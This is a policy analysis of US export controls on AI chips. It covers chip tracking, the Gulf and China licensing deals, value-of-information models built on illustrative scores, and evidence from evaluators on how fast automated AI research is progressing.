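| Location tracking | Shows when chips have moved to another country | Buyers may distrust a chip that reports on them | Works while the chip keeps reporting |
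| Site security | Makes it harder to steal model weights | Expensive buildings and staff checks | Needs inspectors with access |
| Operation by a trusted firm | The operator can spot large training runs and shut out users | The buyer gains less independence | Strong, unless the host state takes over the site |

A cap on the number of chips and a limit on their generation work best together. Measured by TPP, one B200 equals about 2.3 H200s, so a buyer with 23,000 H200s has roughly as much computing power on paper as a buyer with 10,000 B200s. The first buyer pays for more buildings and electricity and has more trouble getting its chips to work together, but a rich state can manage both. Limiting only the generation therefore mostly raises the buyer's costs.

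A fee on exported chips does little to protect anyone from a dangerous AI system. If the chipmaker passes on a 25 per cent fee in full, a buyer with a fixed budget gets 80 chips instead of 100. The fee also gives the seller's government a reason to let sales continue, because stopping them would end the revenue.

Security standards for data centres mainly protect the models on the chips. They make sense if an American company runs its best model in a foreign data centre where thieves could copy the weights. A hospital that runs a model anyone can download has no secret weights, so the same standards would only add to its costs.

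If the buyer breaks a promise after delivery, the seller's main remedy is to refuse the next shipment. That works on a buyer that needs more chips every year, but not on one that already has enough for what it wants to do. If advanced AI is a superweapon, the second kind of buyer is the one to worry about.

### Tracking chips after delivery

Location tracking relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays along the route make the chip seem further away than it is, and several servers give a better estimate than one.

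Chip tracking is still imprecise. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports from a working group of specialists that early versions were accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but perhaps not northern Vietnam from southern China. The group saw tracking as a way to decide where to send inspectors, starting with chips that stop reporting or turn up in the wrong country. Nvidia says its software can't disable a chip, so if an official finds one in Shenzhen, someone still has to shut it off in person.

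In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol their chips in its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and by default the system didn't share locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

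On 30 November Nvidia went further and said it would require the system for all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will use it to verify the identity and location of chips when BIS audits them, and will also inspect sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. A single large data centre can hold that many. The article also reports that Nvidia had not said what would happen to companies that failed to comply. The requirement also seems to leave out buyers that aren't cloud companies, such as a ministry with its own cluster.

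Congress may make tracking a legal requirement. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect when advanced AI chips sent abroad are diverted. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defence bill. That bill has passed every year for half a century, though Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it still had to pass.

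The act may require less than its supporters suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that tracking is only one way to comply with the version a House committee approved in March 2026. The Commerce Department could instead accept periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, and it would have up to a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a company expecting an inspection can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make short-notice visits. The objection seems right, but the department could address it by requiring surprise visits. The final text may differ, though Eastland's sources describe the changes as minimal.

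Better tracking would also help officials interpret evidence they already have. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The developers could have used smuggled chips in China or rented ones in Malaysia. Officials can't tell which from the weights alone, but a record of where the chips were might help them find out.

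### The AI Diffusion Rule

With the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the United States tried to set conditions on chip sales to nearly the whole world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule was meant to avoid moving critical technology offshore and to ensure that the world's AI runs "on American rails". The first aim suits a world where advanced AI is a superweapon and the second suits one where it is a general-purpose technology, so the rule was meant as a hedge from the start.

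The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits, and countries under an arms embargo, including China, stayed shut out. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* puts the cap for most other countries at 50,000 GPUs each, which a country could double by signing an agreement with Washington. BIS measured the cap in total processing performance (TPP) instead of chips, so newer models used it up faster. If the 50,000 chips were H100s, the cap was about 790 million TPP, which would cover only about 22,000 B200s.

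A company could escape its host country's cap and get its own allowance by becoming a "validated end user", an operator that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company in return had to meet requirements on ownership, staff and suppliers, and follow FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security. The rule therefore combined a cap with site security and trusted operators, and the separate allowance gave buyers a reason to accept the stricter terms.

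The protection would have had serious drawbacks. Countries that posed little danger got the same cap as countries that posed more. BIS also declined to publish allowances for later years, so an Indian or Polish company planning a five-year project couldn't tell how many chips it could buy in the fourth year. Chavez (2025) reports in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that important partners, including allies, complained that nobody had explained whether politics, technical risk or intended use had put them in the lower tier.

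The caps were never tested. The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office, and the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Officials were told not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The United States had annoyed its partners and got almost no protection in return. The rule could work as a hedge only if it stayed in place until the danger arrived, and the next administration opposed it.

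### The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The new administration replaced the single rule with separate deals. In May 2025 it announced partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which offered money and land for data centres and wanted American chips. The Saudi partnership alone included over $80 billion of investment between the United States and Saudi Arabia, according to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*.

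The main safeguard in the Emirates was to let American companies run most of the chips. Under a preliminary agreement, the country could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips a year. About 400,000 would go to American firms such as Microsoft and Oracle for their data centres there, and 100,000 to G42, the Emirati company that had earlier cut its ties to Huawei. Chavez expected the licences to exclude Chinese technology and staff, require operators to keep logs, and give the United States a right to inspect.

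A smaller deal from 2024 shows what detailed terms can look like. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, and the two companies signed an agreement that both governments helped negotiate. G42 owns the building, but Microsoft runs the cloud inside it and controls access to the chips. G42 must keep Chinese organisations out, and a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in an Emirati court. That gives Microsoft a remedy besides withholding new chips, though a fine might not deter a government that thought it was close to a decisive system.

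HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned company, has two projects that give the supplier very different amounts of control. Amazon will run the cloud services in one. HUMAIN will own and operate the other, a cluster that starts with 18,000 Blackwell chips, and it hopes to have hundreds of thousands within five years. When Chavez wrote in October 2025, neither project had a public agreement like Microsoft's, and nobody had disclosed an export licence for the 18,000 chips.

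Even a well-designed licence can weaken as a site grows, a problem Chavez calls drift. Suppose officials approve a data centre with 100,000 chips, and its operator adds 5,000 every three months. Each addition looks minor, but after three years the site has 160,000 chips and nobody has reviewed it as a whole. A licence could prevent this by setting a total above which the operator needs a new review.

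Gulf money also helps pay for American AI companies and their data centres, so the US government could hurt its own firms by stopping chip shipments to the Gulf. As the investment grows, the threat to stop shipments becomes less believable. Chavez warns that the United States might end up tied to projects worth billions of dollars that it could no longer influence.

The Microsoft deal is a hedge because it supplies a partner while letting an American company cut off users. The 400,000 chips for American firms could also be a hedge if the final terms are as strict. The cluster that HUMAIN runs itself is closer to a bet that AI is a general-purpose technology, or that Saudi Arabia will remain friendly if AI proves to be a superweapon. Egan recommends a limit that would reduce the stakes. Partners would get large amounts of computing power, but the biggest training clusters would stay in the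 United States and its closest allies. A planned Emirati campus drawing five gigawatts would test that limit, because it could rival the largest sites anywhere.

### The H200 licences for China

The United States took a greater risk when it offered chips to China itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in return for a 25 per cent fee, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the detailed terms in January. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse an application. Now they would consider each one on its merits if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips were too powerful to qualify.

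The exporter has to certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network. An American laboratory must test samples from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, which collects the fee as a 25 per cent tariff when they enter.

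The cap was loose. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let China buy nearly a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese chipmakers expected to make in 2026. A million H200s total about 16 billion TPP, over 1,300 times what a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies before its supplier needs a licence under the November 2026 rule.

American officials can check the cap, the test and the tariff before the chips leave, but they have much less power over what happens afterwards. Tang and Tran point out that a buyer can redirect chips after import or hide behind a shell company, and that civilian and military use are often hard to separate in China. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but it can't inspect a data centre in Beijing as it can one in Texas. Nvidia's location software wouldn't have helped much either, because in February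 2026 it seemed to work only on Blackwell chips, and the H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation.

Few chips reached China for most of 2026. In August Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as near zero, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) says this figure may include chips other than the H200. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, several of which had received about 10,000 chips each. Another 600,000 or so remained in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was restricting imports.

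The low numbers therefore don't show that the American conditions worked. If China had admitted every chip on offer, the same terms would have let through hundreds of thousands more, and the United States would have had no reliable way to limit their use. The licences were a bet that China couldn't do decisive harm with H200s. The cap and the ban on Blackwell sales limited the risk, but they didn't give the seller a way to back out. A hedge would have been to sell the chips in smaller batches, releasing each one only after the buyer proved how it had used the last.

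### How long a sale binds the seller

Supporters of such sales can reply that a buyer who never adds chips to its cluster will soon fall behind, even if the cluster matches the world's largest today. This assumes that the performance of the leading AI computing clusters keeps growing as it did between 2019 and 2025, by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

| Time after the sale | Leading cluster, compared with today | The buyer's cluster, as a share of the leading one |
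|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.6 times | 63% |
| One year | 2.5 times | 40% |
| Two years | 6.3 times | 16% |
| Three years | 15.6 times | 6% |

The share is 1 divided by 2.5 to the power of the number of years, so it drops below a tenth after two and a half years. A government that regrets a sale therefore faces the worst effects for two or three years, which is far better than if it had sold something that kept its relative value for decades.

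A fixed cap of 50,000 chips gives the buyer a shrinking share of the world's computing power as the total grows, but a cap of 50 per cent of American sales can grow as fast as those sales do. The percentage cap on the H200 carries less of this risk because it applies to a single ageing product that American customers are replacing. If officials approved each new generation on the same terms, China could keep buying half as many new chips as the United States.

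The decline is also less reassuring if the decisive period is short. The chips will be nearly worthless in three years, but if the decisive period falls within six months of delivery, the buyer will still have at least 63 per cent of the leading cluster's computing power.

Even old chips become more useful in absolute terms. Egan notes that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. That is four and a half halvings in three years, so after three years a buyer could use the same chips to train a model that would have needed about 23 times as much computing power at the time of purchase.

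Suppose a dangerous system takes 20 times as much computing power as the leader and the buyer can each put into one training run today. If both learn of new methods at the same time, the leader gets there in about 18 months through bigger clusters and better algorithms, while the buyer takes about 35 months through better algorithms alone. Selling the buyer no more chips therefore gives the leader a head start of about 16 months. That may decide the contest if a short lead is enough, but it won't stop the buyer from eventually building the system.

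The buyer may not need to train a model, because it could steal a finished one or download an open one. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have just enough memory to hold one copy of a one-terabyte model, and a company with 10,000 H200s could run up to 1,250 copies. Those chips will run the same copies in three years if they still work. A seller who worries about model theft should therefore focus more on how many chips the buyer has in total than on how old they are.

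### Whether sales keep buyers dependent

Supporters of chip sales also expect the sales to keep buyers dependent on American technology. When BIS issued the H200 rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has equated winning the AI race with market share.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), published a week after the H200 announcement, argues that this reasoning applied to 5G but doesn't apply to AI chips. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use Huawei's software, because they come as one system, whereas an AI chip can run almost any model. Of 103 models that Chinese developers made in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, but this didn't make their users customers of American AI companies.

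Chip sales may even help China's AI companies compete. Many companies and governments prefer models they can download and adapt, and in late 2025 most of the best ones were Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen had just overtaken Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. A ministry in Nairobi that buys Nvidia chips may well use them to run Qwen. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the American order to promote AI exports, has acknowledged that the United States could subsidise foreign data centres that run Chinese models.

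The critique is convincing about models and applications, but less so about chips. AI Frontiers says that Chinese chips are harder and more expensive to use for training, partly because their software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, the programming tools most AI developers know. This is a form of dependence, because an engineer who has spent years writing code for CUDA has a good reason to order Nvidia chips again, and an employer in a country with no chip industry to support has little reason to object.

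The article also gives reasons to doubt that the United States needs to hurry. It estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 AI chips, well short of Chinese demand, and Huawei's own plans didn't include a chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. If so, refusing a sale in 2026 was unlikely to lose the market to Huawei immediately. But a data centre lasts longer than the chips in it, and a partner planning one now may choose its supplier with 2028 in mind.

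The dependence argument is weaker for China than for partners. Tang and Tran think China would use imported H200s only until its own factories can make enough chips, and China's government has been limiting imports to protect the growth of domestic production. In Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, which have no comparable chip industry, early sales are more likely to lead to later ones.

A buyer's dependence also gives the seller little protection if advanced AI is a superweapon, because chips already delivered keep working even if the seller withdraws. To turn chip sales into lasting use of American models, the supplier has to provide the models too. Ball suggests that American developers help build data centres abroad and run their own services in them, as OpenAI offers to do for foreign governments. The host would get computing power on its own soil, and the American company would keep operating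 there after the chips arrived.

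## Deciding whether to wait for better evidence

A government that sells chips this year can't get them back next year, when it will know more about AI. It could instead delay the sale and pay to gather evidence in the meantime. This makes sense only if the evidence arrives while the government can still act on it and at least one possible result would change what the government does.

### What perfect foresight is worth

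The value of information is how much better officials can expect a decision to turn out if they get certain evidence before making it. The invented scores from the comparison of strategies are enough to calculate it. Denial scores 70 points in the superweapon world and 40 in the general-purpose technology world, diffusion scores 10 and 90, and conditional access scores 55 and 75. Suppose officials put the chance of a superweapon world at 40 per cent.

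If they have to choose now, conditional access is best, with an expected value of 67 points, compared with 58 for diffusion and 52 for denial. With a perfect forecaster, they would choose denial and score 70 if the forecast was a superweapon, or choose diffusion and score 90 if it was a general-purpose technology. Their expected score before hearing the forecast would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 90 = 82 points. The forecast is therefore worth 15 points, the difference between 82 and the 67 they would expect from choosing now.

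Real evidence is never perfect, so it can be worth at most 15 points. If officials think an intelligence programme would cost the equivalent of 20 points, they can turn it down without assessing its sources. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for public health modellers, also treats the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what any study could add. It adds that information has value only if it changes the decision.

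The officials can use this ceiling even if they disagree on the odds. Perfect foresight is worth the same 15 points at any chance between 25 and 70 per cent, because conditional access is the best choice throughout that range and falls 15 points short of the ideal in both worlds. Having a good compromise makes it less urgent to find out who is right. Without conditional access, the best choice at 40 per cent would be diffusion, with 58 points, and foresight would be worth 24.

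### Evidence that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a panel of experts will report next year on which world is coming, and that it will be right 80 per cent of the time whichever world it is. If the panel warns of a superweapon, the chance of a superweapon world is still less than 80 per cent, because the officials started out thinking that world the less likely one. Bayes' theorem combines the warning with the starting odds:

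(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.44 ≈ 73 per cent

The calculation divides the chance of a correct warning by the chance of any warning, correct or false. At 73 per cent, denial is worth 61.8 points and conditional access 60.5, so the officials would switch to denial.

The panel gives the all-clear 56 per cent of the time. When it does, the chance of a superweapon world falls to 14 per cent, and diffusion becomes the best choice, with 78.6 points. Weighting the two results by how often they occur gives 0.44 × 61.8 + 0.56 × 78.6 = 71.2 points, which is 4.2 points more than the officials could expect without the panel.

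| How often the panel is right | Value in points | Value if conditional access is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 15 | 24 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 13.2 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 7.8 |
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 |

A panel that is right 60 per cent of the time is of no use to officials who can choose conditional access. A warning would raise their estimate of the chance of a superweapon world to 50 per cent and an all-clear would lower it to 31 per cent, but conditional access is the best choice in both cases. At these odds, a panel has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for its advice to improve their decision.

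Most of the value of the 80 per cent panel comes from the all-clear. The option to switch to diffusion adds 3.6 points, compared with 0.6 for the option to switch to denial. The panel would therefore lose most of its value if the legislature would never let the government loosen its controls.

These numbers illustrate a general theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 and Skyrms discusses in *The Value of Knowledge*. Free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation, and it improves the decision if there is any chance that it will change the choice. The theorem assumes that people will respond sensibly to what they learn and that gathering the evidence doesn't alter the situation. The second assumption fails in an example Skyrms takes from an Abbott and Costello film, where Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

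### Choices that can't be reversed

The panel's report would be useless to a government that had already sold the chips. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to account for choices like this sale, which close off later ones. Arrow and Fisher (1974) did so in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) did so in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Both used environmental examples. Henry's was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

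OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government that can clear a forest for farming now, or wait one period and learn how valuable the forest is. If it waits and the forest proves valuable, keeping it is worth 320 in total and clearing it late is worth 140. If the forest proves ordinary, keeping it is worth 60 and clearing it late is still worth 140. Waiting therefore lets the government keep a valuable forest or clear an ordinary one, a choice it loses by clearing the forest now.

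Chip policy fits the same pattern. Suppose there are two periods of equal length, and everyone learns after the first whether AI is a superweapon. The total score is the average of the two periods' scores, and the chance that AI is a superweapon is again 40 per cent.

| Policy in the first period | First period | Second period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, which the government can't undo | 58 | 58 | 58 |
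| Denial | 52 | 82 | 67 |
| Diffusion, if the government could undo it | 58 | 82 | 70 |
| Conditional access | 67 | 82 | 74.5 |

A government that has kept its choices open scores 82 points in the second period, the same score that perfect foresight gave earlier, because it can now pick the best strategy for the world it is in. A government that diffused first is stuck with diffusion, which scores 10 in the superweapon world.

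An official who ignored the chance to learn would compare only the first-period scores and prefer diffusion to denial, 58 to 52. With learning included, denial scores higher, 67 to 58. Henry proved more generally that decision-makers who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula for option value, which is what a government gains by keeping its choices open. It equals the average of the best scores minus the best average score. Here that is 82 − 67 = 15 points in the second period, or 7.5 when averaged over both periods. Fisher stresses that option value is a conditional value of information, so the government gains only if it will learn more and can still change course when it does.

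Denial may be hard to undo as well. If partners sign long contracts with Chinese suppliers during the first period, later diffusion might reach only 60 points in the general-purpose technology world instead of 90. If conditional access would do no better there, because it would need the same lost customers, the second period is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64 points, and denying first averages 58, the same as permanent diffusion. An argument from irreversibility therefore needs to count the lasting losses on both sides. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where neither the money spent on cutting emissions nor the climate lost to warming can be recovered.

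Actual chip sales fall somewhere between the two diffusion rows, because sold chips age and the buyer's advantage fades. If the score rises in a straight line from 58, when sales can't be undone, to 70, when they can be undone completely, diffusing first would match denial's 67 points if the government could recover three-quarters of that 12-point difference. Recovering that much is plausible over five years but not over six months.

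Conditional access has the highest average because it does well in the first period and, in this model, leaves the government free to move either way. In practice, the government would probably have less freedom than that. If enough chips leaked that later denial could score only 60 points in the superweapon world, starting with conditional access would average 72.5, still the best of the four.

These results are clearest for all-or-nothing choices such as clearing a forest. Economists have found that they often fail when a government can choose how much to commit, as it can with chips. Option value can also matter less than more ordinary concerns. The OECD chapter cites research on forests in Costa Rica in which option value did justify more conservation, but mattered less than issues such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Similarly, leaks that cut the score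 for conditional access from 55 to 30 would reduce its expected value by 10 points, more than the 7.5 that the chance to learn adds.

### How well anyone can measure automated research

In the example, everyone learns the truth on a fixed date, but real evidence comes in pieces and people dispute it. The most relevant evidence concerns AI systems that do AI research, because the case that a short lead could be decisive depends mainly on them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revisit their longer timelines if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. But the best records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of who wrote which code, belong to the laboratories. Much of what the public knows comes from researchers who have an incentive to emphasise AI's contribution.

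METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, provides an outside measure called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks. At least one model had already reached that limit. Officials could tell that the model was very capable, but not whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

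METR updated its tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on those that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who carried out the work, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

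The weakness in judgement matters because an AI system that can write code but can't tell which experiment is worth running still needs people to direct it. But METR tested public models, and the laboratories have newer ones.

Even below the ceiling, time horizons are easy to misread. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Officials can't assume that two successive doublings of the horizon represent equal progress.

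### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An evaluator who works inside a company can see unreleased models and internal records. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but was very unsure of that number too.

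The investigation also showed why outsiders shouldn't rely on employees' impressions of their own lab. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a person who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Access to internal models affected the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The newer internal models made that argument hard to defend and helped raise the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's index from 1.7 times to 1.9. He also reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find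 a substantial acceleration.

The public can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR had seen no major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion, and readers can't judge it because the analysis of what might slow progress is missing. Decision-makers can use the evidence only if they can see it or trust someone who has. A government could require confidential access to the full version before granting something the company wants.

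Suppose officials had thought beforehand that METR had a 90 per cent chance of finding a doubling in a superweapon world and a 60 per cent chance in a general-purpose technology world, since software companies that adopt AI coding tools might speed up in either one. Finding a doubling would then raise the chance of a superweapon world from 40 to 50 per cent, and conditional access would remain the best choice. If METR had found no doubling, the chance would have dropped to 14 per cent and diffusion would have been best. On these invented figures, the investigation had an expected value of 1.8 points before it began, even though its result left the policy unchanged.

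Other data from AI companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI, and finds that systems complete much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete in the company's own work with an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly than well-known forecasts implied.

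The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. METR measured how fast models improve on tasks that are easy to check, and Naam looked at how long a messy task they can finish. A laboratory could be speeding up because its researchers have better AI assistants, even though the assistants can't yet work alone for a week. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company hadn't published anything as detailed. Nobody can make a direct comparison until evaluators apply the same measures in several laboratories.

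None of these measurements covers military advantage, so slow progress in automated research would do more to rule out a superweapon world than fast progress would do to confirm one.

### Counting China's chips

An estimate of China's computing power would help officials judge how long denial could delay China if AI is a superweapon, though they couldn't determine from it whether AI is one.

Public estimates of China's AI computing power are uncertain and easy to quote selectively. Testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. He also said that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* forecasts that China will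 have extraordinary amounts of both electricity and computing power a decade from now because of its large energy projects and improving chip industry.

Both could be right, because China may have few chips of its own in 2026 and plenty in 2035. Officials most need to know about the years in between. Counting only Huawei's output also leaves out chips from other Chinese makers and chips that Chinese companies have imported, smuggled or rented.

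A bill before Congress would require a better count of China's AI chips. It was introduced in the Senate on 7 August 2026, according to AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) would require a report on China's total AI computing capacity, with details of the five most capable organisations, the chips they use, where those chips came from and where the data centres are. The report would also cover how many usable chips Chinese factories produce and how far leading Chinese models can automate AI research, which would link the chip count to the question of whether advanced AI is a superweapon.

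IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version 47 to 0 in January. The report would be public, with a classified annex if needed, so partner governments could read most of it too.

Timing is the bill's main weakness. The first report would be due 180 days after the bill became law, and others would follow yearly for three years. If the president signed it on the last day of 2026, the first report might not arrive until the end of June 2027. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative systems appear in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators in real time, even if each is imperfect.

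The count is worth more to some officials than to others, and people who favour denial have the most reason to want this bill. Suppose officials think denial is equally likely to score 70 or 30 in the superweapon world, depending on how many chips China can make, and that the other scores stay the same. An official who puts the chance of that world at 40 per cent will choose conditional access even if the report shows that denial works, so the report has no value for this choice. An official who puts the chance at 80 per cent would switch to denial if the report showed that denial works, so the report is worth 2.5 points to that official.

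### Learning from rented computing power

There seems to be no public account of how much the US government has learned from Chinese developers who rent chips in American data centres, so nobody outside government can assess the evidence.

The evidence is probably biased, since the developers with the most to hide are the most likely to avoid American servers. If officials see only ordinary chatbots and shopping tools there, a secret project may still be running in a data centre they can't see. They would therefore learn more from finding something worrying than from finding nothing, but most of the panel's value in the earlier example came from being able to trust an all-clear.

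Hosting also breaks the rule that gathering evidence shouldn't change the situation, because the developers get to use the chips while officials watch. If that help lowered the score in the superweapon world by 15 points, whatever the government did afterwards, the average loss would be 6 points at a 40 per cent chance of being in that world. That is more than the 4.2 points gained from evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time. Smaller rentals would reduce the loss, but officials would also learn less about what a developer could do with a large cluster.

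### The price of waiting

Waiting for better evidence still requires choosing an interim policy, because refusing shipments is denial and letting sales continue is diffusion. The two-period example favours conditional access.

The evidence may come too late. Suppose AI is a superweapon and there is an even chance that the decisive moment comes before anyone recognises that it is one. A government that started with conditional access would then sometimes score only 55 points because it had not switched to denial in time, and its average would fall from 74.5 to 73. Starting with diffusion, even if the government could reverse it, would fall from 70 points to 64 and become worse than starting with denial.

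These losses look small because of how the invented scores are set. If the stakes in the superweapon world are ten times as large, denial is the better policy while waiting. It would average 319 points and conditional access about 300, even if the evidence always arrived on time. The choice between waiting under strict controls and waiting under looser ones therefore depends on how much a country's survival is worth, which is what divided the officials earlier and which evidence about laboratories can't settle.

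The METR investigation, for example, took 11 weeks, and the report came out a week later. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 11 weeks as it once made in 22. If AI research keeps accelerating, each evaluation of the same length will be more out of date than the last.

Partners and rivals will also act during the wait. If strict conditions drove away enough partners to lower later diffusion from 90 points to 80, starting with conditional access would average 71.5 points. Beijing could use the time to build factories or train models on chips it already has.

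Governments and companies may also react to the search for evidence. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that an experiment can change what competitors do, so the usual calculations of the value of information need adjusting. If Washington announced that it would lift its controls once China could make enough of its own chips, Beijing would have a reason to exaggerate its output. If Washington announced that any sign of automated research would bring a ban, American laboratories that sell abroad would have a reason to play down what their systems can do. Officials can reduce this problem by using several sources of evidence controlled by different people.

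In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet regulating it heavily. They would have governments spend almost without limit on information, expertise and flexible legal powers. They think the stakes are high enough to justify this spending even if there were a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money. They also warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond in a measured way.

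The point about lead times is persuasive and applies to chips. A warning in 2028 that a rival is training a dangerous system would help little if the government had no legal power to cut off the chip rental. The argument for almost unlimited spending is weaker. High stakes raise the value of evidence only if the evidence could change the choice. The 60 per cent panel could not change it, so the panel is worth nothing however large its budget. Spending on the ability to act is easier to defend, because it makes later evidence more useful.

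### Slowing development to gain time

Developers could also give everyone more time by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

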